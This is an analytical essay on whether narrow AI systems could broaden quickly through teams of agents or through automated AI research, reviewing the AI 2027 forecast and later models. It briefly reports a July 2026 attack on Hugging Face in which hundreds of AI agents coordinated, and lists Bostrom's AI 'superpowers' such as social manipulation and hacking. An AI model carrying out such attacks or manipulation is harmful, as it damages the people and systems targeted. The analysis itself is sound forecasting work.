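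Kilov argues that if we call human experts intelligent despite their narrow expertise, we should say the same of an AI made up of millions of specialised modules. He is replying to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who think intelligence means solving many problems with a few general ideas, and who contrast this with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators". He also describes a 1998 chess event in which people played with computer assistance. Garry Kasparov had beaten his opponent 4–0 a month earlier, but this time he only drew 3–3, because the computers did the tactical calculation that had given him much of his advantage.

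Kilov's argument is a good one for applying the word "intelligence" to such a system. A client with a patent problem doesn't care whether the advice comes from one network or fifty. But Kilov doesn't explain how the system would choose the right modules, resolve disagreements between them or combine their answers. In the chess event, a strong human player did that work. For the patent, an orchestrator would have to recognise that a detail of the biology weakens a legal claim, which a specialist in either field might miss.

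Genewein and colleagues describe how AI teams might outgrow human organisations. A chief executive can't talk to every employee, so information passes through layers of managers. An AI executive could communicate with every agent directly, and if the agents were copies of one model, they might also share its goals. This could make an AI organisation much more capable than any of its members. But those members would already have general human-level ability, and Genewein and colleagues observe that today's AI teams often gain efficiency from working in parallel rather than from specialising. For example, a hundred copies can read a hundred documents faster than one copy can, but one copy could eventually read them all.

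### Coordination as a separate skill

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) offers an economic model of when a team outperforms its members. The model separates competence (skill at particular tasks) from coordination (the ability to work well with others).

In their main example, a firm needs both coding and writing. Its competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills:

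competence = 2 / (1 / coding + 1 / writing).

A coder with a score of 9 in coding and 1 in writing has a competence of 1.8. A firm made up only of such coders also has a competence of 1.8, whatever its size. If half of its members are instead writers with the opposite scores, the firm averages 5 in each skill and its competence rises to 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". It lets a team of ordinary people with different strengths outperform copies of an AI that is better than the average person.

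Under the same formula, extra depth in one field can help a specialist only a little. If the coders improved tenfold, from 9 to 90, but got no better at writing, the firm's competence would rise only from 1.8 to about 1.98. Even infinite coding skill would raise it only to 2. A theorem prover is similarly limited in work that also requires knowledge of law. However, the harmonic mean is an assumption, and in some jobs a strong skill can make up for a weak one.

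Coordination determines how well a firm grows. If m is the number of members and c is their average coordination score, output per member is

competence × e^(1.75m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1).

The exponential term represents the gains from dividing up the work, which level off as the firm grows. When c is below 1, the last term shrinks with size, because members have to spend more effort keeping up with one another. Output per member is then highest at

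m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1.

The best firm size is 6 members at a score of 0.75, about 17 at 0.9, and 174 at 0.99. Above 1, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per member. Imas and colleagues call agents above this threshold "supercooperative".

The best size for a firm does not depend on how competent its members are. If AI agents coordinated as well as the average person in the example, the best all-AI firm would have about seven copies, even if they were superhuman at every task. So an AI could be far better than people at mathematics, law and biology and still gain little from working in a team of thousands of copies.

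Imas and colleagues give several reasons why AI might eventually cross the threshold. People forget things, struggle to explain what they know and have careers of their own to protect, whereas copies of one model can pass on their complete working notes and pursue the same goal. Imas and colleagues say they chose the formula's form and the value 1.75 for illustration, so it can't be used to determine whether these advantages are enough. That has to be tested empirically.

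### Shared mistakes and failed hand-offs

Two simple calculations show why a large team of copies may disappoint. The first concerns mistakes that the copies have in common. Suppose n copies each estimate the damages a court will award, and the owner averages their answers. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

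estimates with unrelated errors. When ρ is 0.5, 1,000 copies are worth 1,000 / 500.5, or about 2 independent estimates. Ten copies are already worth 1.8, so the other 990 add almost nothing. One copy each of two equally accurate models with unrelated errors would do as well as the whole thousand.

How strongly the copies' errors are correlated depends on the task. Copies that generate answers with some randomness will make different slips in arithmetic, and averaging or voting can remove many of those. But a gap in the model's knowledge affects every copy. All copies of KataGo would be vulnerable to the same ring trick, and all copies of a model that had never learned about a change in patent law would give the same outdated advice.

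Owners can reduce the correlation by using models with different training, or by giving the copies different sources of information. If ρ falls to 0.1, 1,000 copies are equivalent to about 10 independent estimates. A reliable way of checking answers helps even more, because the team then needs only one correct answer. In mathematics, Lean can identify one valid proof among a thousand failures, but much of law has no reliable checker. If none of the copies can produce a correct answer, a checker can only show that they have all failed.

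The second calculation concerns work that passes from one agent to another. If each hand-off succeeds 95% of the time and the job needs ten, the chance that all succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. One agent working alone can also make mistakes over a long job, but it doesn't have to compress what it knows into a message ten times.

Checking each hand-off improves the odds. Suppose a checker catches 80% of failures, never rejects good work, and sends each failure back for one more try. The success rate for each hand-off rises from 95% to 98.8% (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95), and the chance of finishing the job rises from 60% to about 89%. A checker that is a copy of the worker and misses the same things might catch only 20% of failures, which would raise the chance of finishing to just 66%.

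Redundancy can improve reliability further. If three agents with unrelated errors carry out each step and the majority decides, each step succeeds about 99.3% of the time and all ten succeed 93% of the time. There is no gain if the three agents always fail together. Voting also takes three times as much work and requires answers that the agents can compare, which is much easier for a filing date than for a legal brief.

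### What happens at equal cost

A team usually uses more computing power than one agent, and a single agent often does better too when it thinks longer or makes several attempts. A fair test should therefore give the team and the single agent about the same amount of computing power.

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the company's Research feature, in which a lead agent plans the search, sends three to five other agents to look for information in parallel, and combines what they find. According to *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, the team scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test. But it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the improvement may have come from using more tokens. The agents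 can look up information on many subjects, but that is a narrower skill than doing expert work in those subjects.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model produces while working out an answer. The questions required several facts in sequence, such as a film's director, then the director's birthplace, then that town's population. They tried five kinds of team, including a planner with a chain of workers, a pair of debaters, and a group with roles such as fact extractor and sceptic.

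At a budget of 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 38.0% for debate and 37.6% for the chain of workers. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. There, debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela say that the budget left the models too little room for useful reasoning. They also found that Google's Gemini models didn't follow the limits reliably.

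Their explanation comes from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, so an ideal single agent with all of C never does worse than an agent that reads only the messages. Real models often overlook relevant details in long documents. Teams can become competitive in those cases, because each member has less to read or because one agent filters out distractions for another.

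This theorem applies to copies of one model that work from the same material. If one agent has extensive legal training and another doesn't, the trained agent's messages can contain knowledge that was never in C. The theorem is therefore weak evidence against teams of real specialists.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) states in *PACE* that messages can add information only if the agents have different evidence that is relevant to the answer. Sometimes each agent's evidence is useless alone. For example, suppose three agents each see one random digit, 0 or 1, and the question is whether the sum is odd. Knowing one or two of the digits doesn't help, but all three together determine the answer.

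*PACE* also audits nine earlier studies of AI teams. Teams often looked better when the single agent got only one attempt, but they did worse by an average of 4.2 percentage points when it got several attempts or a matching budget. In results that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi takes from Choi and colleagues (2025), single attempts averaged 67.0% across 14 combinations of model and test, five-agent debates averaged 71.5%, and a majority vote among five attempts averaged 74.7%. The vote used the five answers the agents gave before debating, so the debate lowered the average by 3.2 points compared with voting on those answers.

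Agents sometimes talk one another out of correct answers. Suppose each round of discussion persuades 20% of the agents who are wrong to switch to the right answer, and 10% of those who are right to switch to a wrong one. If 75% start out right, the round gains 5 percentage points and loses 7.5, leaving 72.5%. At these rates, discussion helps only if fewer than about 67% of the agents, or 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), start out right. Debate also uses many more tokens than a single attempt. With five agents, two rounds, and answers about as long as the question, it uses as many as 20 separate attempts would.

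Agents that each hold part of the answer can fail to put it together. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested a freely available model on Hidden Profile, a task in which each agent sees only part of the evidence. The debating agents beat a group of separate attempts that had a smaller budget, but they did worse than random guessing among the four choices. One researcher ran this experiment on one model, and a stronger model might do much better.

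### When dividing the work pays off

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these comparisons, with nine models, six sets of tasks and 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams discussed the task, and hybrid teams combined the two approaches. The table shows average success rates, with each team's change relative to the single agent.

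| Tasks | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (up 81%) | up 57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (up 9%) | down 35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (up 6%) | down 11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (up 2%) | down 19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (down 2%) | down 15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (down 39%) | down 70% |

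Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. The structure of the work made the biggest difference. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, much as in the example from Tomašev and colleagues. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, arrange the materials and make the item in three turns. A centralised team assigned separate agents to the recipe and the inventory, although neither job needed its own agent.

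Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, since the best teams did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. Their full statistical model explained a little over a third of the variation in results not used to fit it.

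The study is often cited for finding that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for centralised teams. These figures estimate how mistakes spread through the record of the agents' work, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Measured by failed tasks, teams had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of a single agent. Error amplification also didn't significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams. An orchestrator's checks plausibly catch mistakes, but these numbers are weak evidence of how much that improves the final result.

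The budgets may not have been equal either. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues matched the average number of reasoning tokens and the maximum number of steps, but describe no enforced limit on tokens for each attempt. Centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for single agents. Some of the large gain in financial analysis may therefore come from the teams doing more work.

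These experiments mostly measure whether dividing up a job helps, and the single agents could already do some of each kind of work. Kim and colleagues varied how the agents communicated, not how they specialised. A direct test of breadth would start with a model that is expert in mathematics but not in ten other fields. Researchers would give a team of its copies different instructions, tools and notes but no further training, and give a single copy the same tools and computing budget. Experts in each field would judge the work without knowing which system produced it. If the team reached expert level in most of the fields and the single copy didn't, organisation alone would have made the system broad.

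Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar standard for recognising a patchwork AGI. The network must routinely solve tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of cognitive fields. They would still count a network that hired people for narrow or physical jobs, though in a weaker sense. If the theorem prover hired a human lawyer for every legal question, it would offer its customers a broader service without becoming any better at law.

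### Larger teams in practice

Teams of AI agents often fail for ordinary organisational reasons. Imas and colleagues cite *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), which found that AI teams failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, depending on the system and the test. Agents worked at cross purposes, lost information in hand-offs, and didn't check results properly. These figures show that combining capable agents doesn't guarantee a capable team. They don't show that teamwork made results worse, because that would require comparison with a single agent's success rate on the same tasks.

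Adding more agents eventually becomes wasteful too. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens teams used to develop applications. Tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams, as agents spent more of their effort on coordination. Total token use kept growing with team size, so eight isn't necessarily the most efficient size. The result is also about efficiency in software development, where every agent already had relevant skills.

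Some much larger jobs have succeeded. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI moved Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That work was all software engineering, and it suits a team unusually well because programmers can divide code into files and run tests to check that the new version behaves like the old one, while a patent application has no comparable set of tests. Imas and colleagues also discuss the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR found that hundreds of agents had coordinated in that attack, though only on computer-security work.

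Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in a September 2026 interview that coordination between agents accounted for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the frontier, according to Imas and colleagues. He gave most of the credit to single agents that can work on a problem for a long time. OpenAI's researchers have found that agents trained as a team easily settle into working separately instead of dividing the job. A developer may therefore have to train agents to coordinate, much as it trains them in law or biology, with tasks that reward them for combining what they know.

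## Would a specialist in AI research build the missing abilities itself?

A superhuman AI researcher differs from other specialists because its job is to make better AI. If the theorem prover is bad at contract law, its owners have to train it further or build something else. A system better than any human at designing and training AI might do that work for them. It could invent a more efficient training method, prepare training environments for law and biology, or design a successor good at both.

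The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He lists six "superpowers" that an AI might have: intelligence amplification, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Intelligence amplification is an AI's ability to make itself and other AI systems more intelligent. Bostrom argues that an AI with this power could use it to obtain the other five, so it would not lack them for long.

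Unlike the transfer route, this argument can hold even if practice in AI research doesn't directly make a system better at law. It requires the AI researcher to be able to build a system that is more intelligent in general, not just better at AI research. The new system must also be able to get whatever information law and biology require. If Hanson is right that intelligence is a large collection of separate tools, building such a system would be hard, because the AI researcher would have to improve thousands of tools one by one. It might still finish soon if it worked fast enough.

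Bostrom describes the speed of such a process as the effort put into improving a system divided by the system's recalcitrance, his term for its resistance to improvement. When people supply the effort, it grows slowly. Once AI supplies most of it, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next, and progress speeds up unless the difficulty of finding improvements grows at least as fast as the effort. The formula does not include values for effort or recalcitrance, and forecasters have since tried to estimate them.

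### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

In April 2025 a small non-profit called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company automates its own research and builds superintelligence within about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the numbers behind this timeline in *Takeoff Forecast*, which divides the year into steps between four milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone | Calendar years to the next milestone |
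| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | the best engineer's coding work in AI research | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | all of the best AI researcher's work | 25 | 19 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than any human | 250 | 95 | 0.16 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | every cognitive task, far better than any human | 2,000 | | |

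The first three systems also work 30 times faster than people, and the company can run 30 copies for every human researcher it has. An AI counts as "far better" here if its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional.

The AI R&D progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. With a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much progress in one week as human researchers alone would make in five. "Software" means the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI. The human-only years are how long the company's staff would need to reach the next milestone without AI help or more computing power for training.

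The multipliers come from rough estimates and small surveys. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but the company would still have to wait for experiments to finish and decide what to try next. They estimate how much the company could gain by concentrating its computers on the best project, running smaller experiments, catching bugs early and testing more ideas at once. They put the combined gain at a factor of about 5.8 and settle on 5.

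For the superhuman AI researcher, a similar breakdown gave a speedup of 417 times, which Kokotajlo and Lifland considered too high. They relied instead on two survey-based estimates, 26 and 24 times. The first begins with a company whose researchers all work 30 times faster. Because the computers are no faster, each researcher has only a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thinking, and they estimate that this cuts progress per hour of thinking to 22% of its usual level. The company would therefore advance about 7 times faster (30 × 0.22). They multiply this by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, then roughly halve the result because copies of one AI would have the same blind spots.

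The increase from 25 to 250 depends on research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. In a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the median estimate was that a company would progress 3.25 times faster if everyone had the best researcher's taste instead of the median researcher's. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps beyond the best human, so the 25 is multiplied by 3.25², or about 10.

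A sample of eight friends is a weak basis for a tenfold increase, and nobody has observed a researcher that far above the human range. The same method produced both the 5 and the discarded figure of 417, which is another reason to doubt the 5.

### From AI research to every field

Widening is part of the last step, in which a superintelligent AI researcher becomes, or builds, a system that is superintelligent at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a median of 95 human-only years for this step and 0.16 calendar years, or about 58 days. The average speed-up is therefore

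95 / 0.16 ≈ 594.

That is consistent with the multipliers. If the speed-up rises from 250 to 2,000 by the same percentage for each human-only year of progress, the step takes

95 / 250 × (1 − 1/8) / ln 8 ≈ 0.16 years,

where 8 is 2,000 / 250. With an average speed-up of only 10, the same research would take about 9.5 years. To finish within a year, the company would need an average speed-up of at least 95. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own 80% interval for the step runs from 0.01 years to more than 100, or from about four days to over a century. They also asked professional forecasters at a company called FutureSearch about the first two steps. The forecasters expected both to take longer than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, but the forecast includes no outside estimate for the last one.

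Broadening the AI's abilities beyond AI research makes up less than half of the last step. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure this step against the jump from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher. They estimate that getting further ahead of the best people in the whole profession, not just in one company, takes a bit less than one such jump, and that extending that superiority to all cognitive tasks takes about half a jump.

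In their typical case, half a jump takes about 17 years of human-only research. The company needs about 10 such years to build an AI equal to its median researcher and 5 more to match its best one, which multiplies the total by 1.5. They assume that each later step of the same size also multiplies the total by 1.5, because progress gets harder. A superintelligent AI researcher is two steps further on, at 15 × 1.5² ≈ 34 years. Half a jump is one more step, which brings the total to about 51 years.

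The table extends this calculation to cases where widening is harder than they think. It assumes that widening starts as soon as the superintelligent AI researcher exists and that the speed-up stays constant.

| Size of widening, in earlier jumps | Human-only years | Time at a speed-up of 250 | Time at a speed-up of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (the forecast) | 17 | 25 days | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 42 | 2 months | 4.2 years |
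| 2 | 137 | 7 months | 14 years |
| 3 | 351 | 17 months | 35 years |

If the speed-up is 250-fold, widening could take a jump four times as large as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect and still be finished in less than a year. If it's 10-fold, even the half a jump they expect would take too long to count as fast. Theize of the speed-up therefore matters more than the exact size of the jump, as long as widening depends on the kind of research that gets sped up.

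They chose half a jump because they expect an AI that is extremely good at AI research to have many skills that transfer to other fields, especially if its training environments are designed to teach general skills. This is their judgement, and they cite no experiment to support it. The small-model experiments on transfer don't settle the question, because AI research involves a much wider mix of skills than contest mathematics.

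The half-jump takes the AI to superintelligence in the other fields, whereas widening only requires expert level in most of them. A superintelligent AI researcher might already be at expert level in law and biology, since Kokotajlo and Lifland expect general abilities to improve throughout the process. But they don't estimate how good it would be at either, so their forecast has no separate date for widening.

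### A slower model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with a simulation, the *AI Futures Model*. It starts with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. This is an easier target than the superhuman coder because the AI doesn't have to match a workforce that is 30 times faster and more numerous. The simulation also adds a milestone, top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), between the superintelligent AI researcher and ASI.

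A TED-AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. More precisely, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. This milestone is a much closer measure of widening than ASI is, though it's still a higher standard than expert level in most fields. The simulation tracks coding and research taste but not law or biology, and AI Futures Project calls its conversion from AI research ability to general ability "very rough". The newer model estimates the speed of AI research more carefully than the old forecast did, but its treatment of widening is still mostly a guess.

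The median takeoff is slower in the new model, mainly because AI's research taste improves more slowly in it. Improvements to AI get harder to find over time, so progress speeds up only if AI gets better at research quickly enough to make up for this. Suppose that every time the total amount of AI research ever done doubles, the AI's research speed doubles r times. To double its speed once, the total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of speed therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI now works twice as fast. The time that a doubling takes, compared with the previous one, is

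2^(1/r) / 2.

If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, each takes longer than the last.

In the April 2025 forecast, each doubling took roughly 70% as long as the one before. In the median case of the new model, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if only research taste improves. If the first doubling takes two months, six doublings, enough to raise a multiplier from 25 to 1,600, would take about 6 months under the April 2025 forecast and 20 months under the new model.

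AI Futures Project based the slower rate on how quickly AI systems had moved through the range of human ability on other measures, whereas the old rate came from one intuitive guess about human-only years. This is better evidence, but it still assumes that research taste improves like the skills that people have measured. The estimate is also very uncertain. In 38% of the simulations, taste alone makes successive doublings faster, and in 17% the effect is at least as strong as in the old forecast. Growing computing power and better coding speed up progress further.

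The December model also corrected the group's separate forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive, which had not properly allowed for software improvements getting harder to find. That correction and several others moved the predicted arrival about three to five years later, but a later start doesn't by itself mean a longer takeoff.

Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added the training time for new models to its simulation, because a better algorithm is of little use until a company has trained a model with it. This change makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, who contributed his own forecast for the first time, also set a minimum of six months from automated coder to TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unknown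 steps that have to happen in sequence.

The group also clarified in August that its forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as technically possible. The forecasts leave out government restrictions and other deliberate slowdowns, which could lengthen the takeoff even if the technical estimates are right.

### Experiments take computing power and time

Many AI researchers have more ideas than they can test. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on AI 2027, explains that nobody can reliably tell in advance which change to a training process will work, so researchers have to train models to find out. Even an unlimited supply of skilled software engineers would therefore not have enough computing power to test all their ideas. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that the AI Futures Model gives a speed-up of about 15 times for infinite coding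 labour. Any further speed-up has to come mostly from better research taste.

The scenario eventually reaches a speed-up of about 2,500. Second Thoughts suggests one way to get there. The AI could choose experiments that are 10 times better, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use 25 times less computing power per experiment. Together, these give 10 × 5 × 2 × 25 = 2,500. Each would be a remarkable achievement, and the gains might not multiply fully, because an experiment that uses 25 times less computing power may also teach less.

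Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the differences between human researchers already show how much taste matters. The friends they surveyed thought that a company staffed only by its best people would progress 6.25 times faster than one staffed by its median people, with the same computers. AI companies also pay their top researchers enormous salaries, which would be strange if only computing power mattered. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign that humans are near the upper limit of taste, and they guess that better selection of experiments alone could eventually speed up progress a thousandfold. The evidence supports the claim that taste is valuable within the human range. When they compare themselves to a caveman wading into the sea and wondering how deep it gets, they more or less acknowledge that the thousandfold figure is speculation.

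A related objection comes from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when part of it stays slow. If a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, the whole process can't go more than 10 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that this limit applies only if the AI does the same research as before. Suppose running experiments takes half the time and can't be sped up, while AI reduces the other half to nothing. The company can then run twice as many experiments. If each one is also three times as valuable, progress is six times faster.

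This answers the simple version of the objection well, but it works less well when one experiment depends on the result of another. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report arguing that limits on parallel work could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI has automated research. Suppose each major test takes a month and its results determine the next design. A company with a million AI researchers would still get only twelve rounds of major tests a year. In the 58 days that Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for the last step, it would finish one round and almost complete a second. The AI researchers would have to learn most of what they needed from smaller, quicker experiments.

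Genewein and colleagues take a middle position. They say a feedback loop can in theory make growth rates rise, but in finite systems friction usually slows growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows when this would happen to automated AI research. A slowdown after the AI has reached expert level in most fields wouldn't prevent its abilities from broadening quickly, but an earlier one could leave the company with an excellent AI researcher that is still mediocre at law.

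### Information from outside the laboratory

The multiplier covers research on AI software, which a company can do almost entirely on its own computers. Second Thoughts argues that broad ability takes more than this kind of research. It gives the example of Waymo, whose engineers have spent many years improving driverless cars by watching what happens on real roads. When the company rented a parking lot next to apartment buildings in San Francisco, its idle cars gathered there at night and honked at one another. Nobody had anticipated this, and a better training algorithm wouldn't have revealed it.

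In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI has to become superhuman at biology with little help from biologists, and at business strategy with little chance to run a business. Research on AI software can reduce how much data a system needs, but the system will still need new data if the existing data lacks the relevant facts. In fields with slow feedback, collecting that data would limit how quickly the AI could learn. If learning to judge a type of drug takes two years of observing patients, speeding up AI research 2,000-fold still leaves two years of observation.

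The best reply is that the AI researcher could develop more efficient learning methods, which would get much more out of existing data and need fewer new experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect artificial data to reduce the need for data from people, and they think a superhuman coder could cheaply build richer and more varied training environments. Kokotajlo adds that a company could learn from all the copies of its AI already at work. These approaches would help a lot in fields with good records or quick tests. But Lifland still lengthens his forecast for the automated coder to allow for data shortages, even though coding is one of the fields with the most data.

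An AI that is skilled at AI research but weak in law would also have trouble telling which of its legal training environments reward bad work. It could ask lawyers, but they would read the results at human speed. They might need to check only a small sample, and the delay could then be weeks rather than years.

Second Thoughts also questions whether strengths and weaknesses will even out as AI improves. Lifland answers that large coding projects require general judgement, such as deciding how to approach a problem and noticing when an approach isn't working, and that an AI would carry this judgement into more subjective jobs. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same kind of argument about general intelligence. Lifland's argument is plausible for the part of a lawyer's work that resembles project management, but it gives little reason to expect that an AI could do the part that depends on knowing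 how a particular judge thinks.

### Is AI research a narrow specialty?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two founders of Mechanize, object that AI research requires such a broad set of abilities that companies may automate most other work first. An AI researcher has to write code, design experiments, read papers, interpret confusing results, manage long projects and predict what will be useful. By the time an AI can do all of this better than any human, it might already be an expert in most fields.

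If they're right, an AI would reach expert ability in other fields soon after it became superhuman at AI research, or even before. But this wouldn't show that a narrow system can quickly become a broad one, because the AI would have gained most of its breadth before it became superhuman at AI research. The company would have broadened it at ordinary speed, without a superhuman AI researcher to help.

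Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that AI research needs broad abilities and that these would transfer to other fields. They still expect companies to automate AI research early, because companies have strong incentives to do so and can easily get the data, and because the work requires only cognitive skills. They also observe that coding has been among the jobs most exposed to automation so far.

Both sides could be partly right. Coding for AI research may be narrow enough to automate early, while research taste may require much of the breadth that Erdil and Barnett describe. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that an AI that had automated only the coding would speed up progress about fivefold. The much larger speed-ups needed for the AI to become capable in other fields quickly would come only after it had mastered research taste too.

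The theorem prover is less well placed than either kind of AI researcher to build the abilities it lacks. It would contribute to AI research but not automate it, so none of the forecast's multipliers apply.

### How much research has AI automated so far?

There is no good measurement of how much faster AI companies progress because of their own AI, which would be the most direct evidence. The AI Futures Project instead estimates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Employees at Anthropic reported a typical uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, compared with 1.25 about seven months earlier. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2.

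He expects an automated coder to arrive when uplift reaches about 20, and he thinks the amount above 1 doubles every five months. Going from 2 to 20 raises that amount from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The automated coder would then arrive in spring 2028. The survey figures suggest a faster trend, but employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and the two surveys selected people differently.

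A company could also measure the share of its research that AI does, but that share wouldn't directly show how much AI speeds up the research. If AI did a quarter of the research instantly and everything else stayed the same, the company would progress about 1.33 times as fast (1 / 0.75). The gain could be larger if researchers spent the time they saved on more valuable problems, or smaller if the AI mostly worked on projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered with.

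The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Such tasks may leave out the hardest parts of a researcher's job. Predicting which of two experiments will work is easier to score than choosing a worthwhile question and writing a convincing paper about it, and may also be easier for an AI to do.

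The group also compared events with its scenario and found that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a respectable record for such an aggressive forecast. But the comparison covers the period before AI automates coding. The large multipliers come later, so the scenario's accuracy so far is only weak evidence for them. The forecast of how research skill spreads to other fields hasn't been tested yet.

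### Forecasts of how long widening takes

Very few forecasts give a time for anything like widening. The closest ones come from the people behind AI 2027.

| Forecast | From | To | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | superintelligent AI researcher | ASI | 0.16 years |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | superhuman coder | ASI | about 1 year |
| Lifland's interview, published August 2026 | automated coder | TED-AI | about 1.25 years |
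| Lifland's interview, published August 2026 | automated coder | ASI | 2 years |

The third row is the best match, because an automated coder is superhuman, or nearly so, in one valuable field, and a TED-AI equals the top experts at virtually everything. Lifland's median is slightly longer than the year or so that counts as fast here, but expert level in most fields would probably come before a TED-AI. He is also very uncertain, and told AXRP that there was about a 20% chance that going from an automated coder to ASI would take more than ten years.

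These medians don't apply to every specialist. Suppose that an AI becomes the world's best mathematician 18 months before another system automates coding, and that a TED-AI arrives 15 months after coding is automated. Widening takes 15 months if we count from the coder and 33 months if we count from the mathematician, so someone could call the same events fast or slow depending on the starting point.

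Subtracting one forecast date from another can give the wrong widening time, even when the same person made both forecasts. Lifland's median date was 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for TED-AI, three years later, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. An example with three equally likely futures shows how this can happen.

| Future | Automated coder | TED-AI | Time between them |
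| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2028 | 2035 | 7 years |
| B | 2032 | 2033 | 1 year |
| C | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |

The median dates are 2032 for the coder and 2035 for TED-AI, but the median time from the coder to TED-AI is one year. The two median dates come from different futures, so the three years between them need not be the gap in any single future.

The same problem affects forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. In July 2026 its median date for the first "weakly general" AI was August 2028, and its median for the first "general AI system" was October 2032. The forecasters weren't estimating the time between the two, and some answered only one of the questions, so the gap of just over four years isn't an estimate of how long an AI would take to become broader.

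The criteria also differ in ways that have little to do with widening. The weaker standard is a set of tests that includes a school mathematics exam and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so a system could meet it without being superhuman in any field. The stronger one requires, among other things, assembling a complicated model car from written instructions. An AI with expert ability in law, physics and biology could still fail because its robot hands were clumsy.

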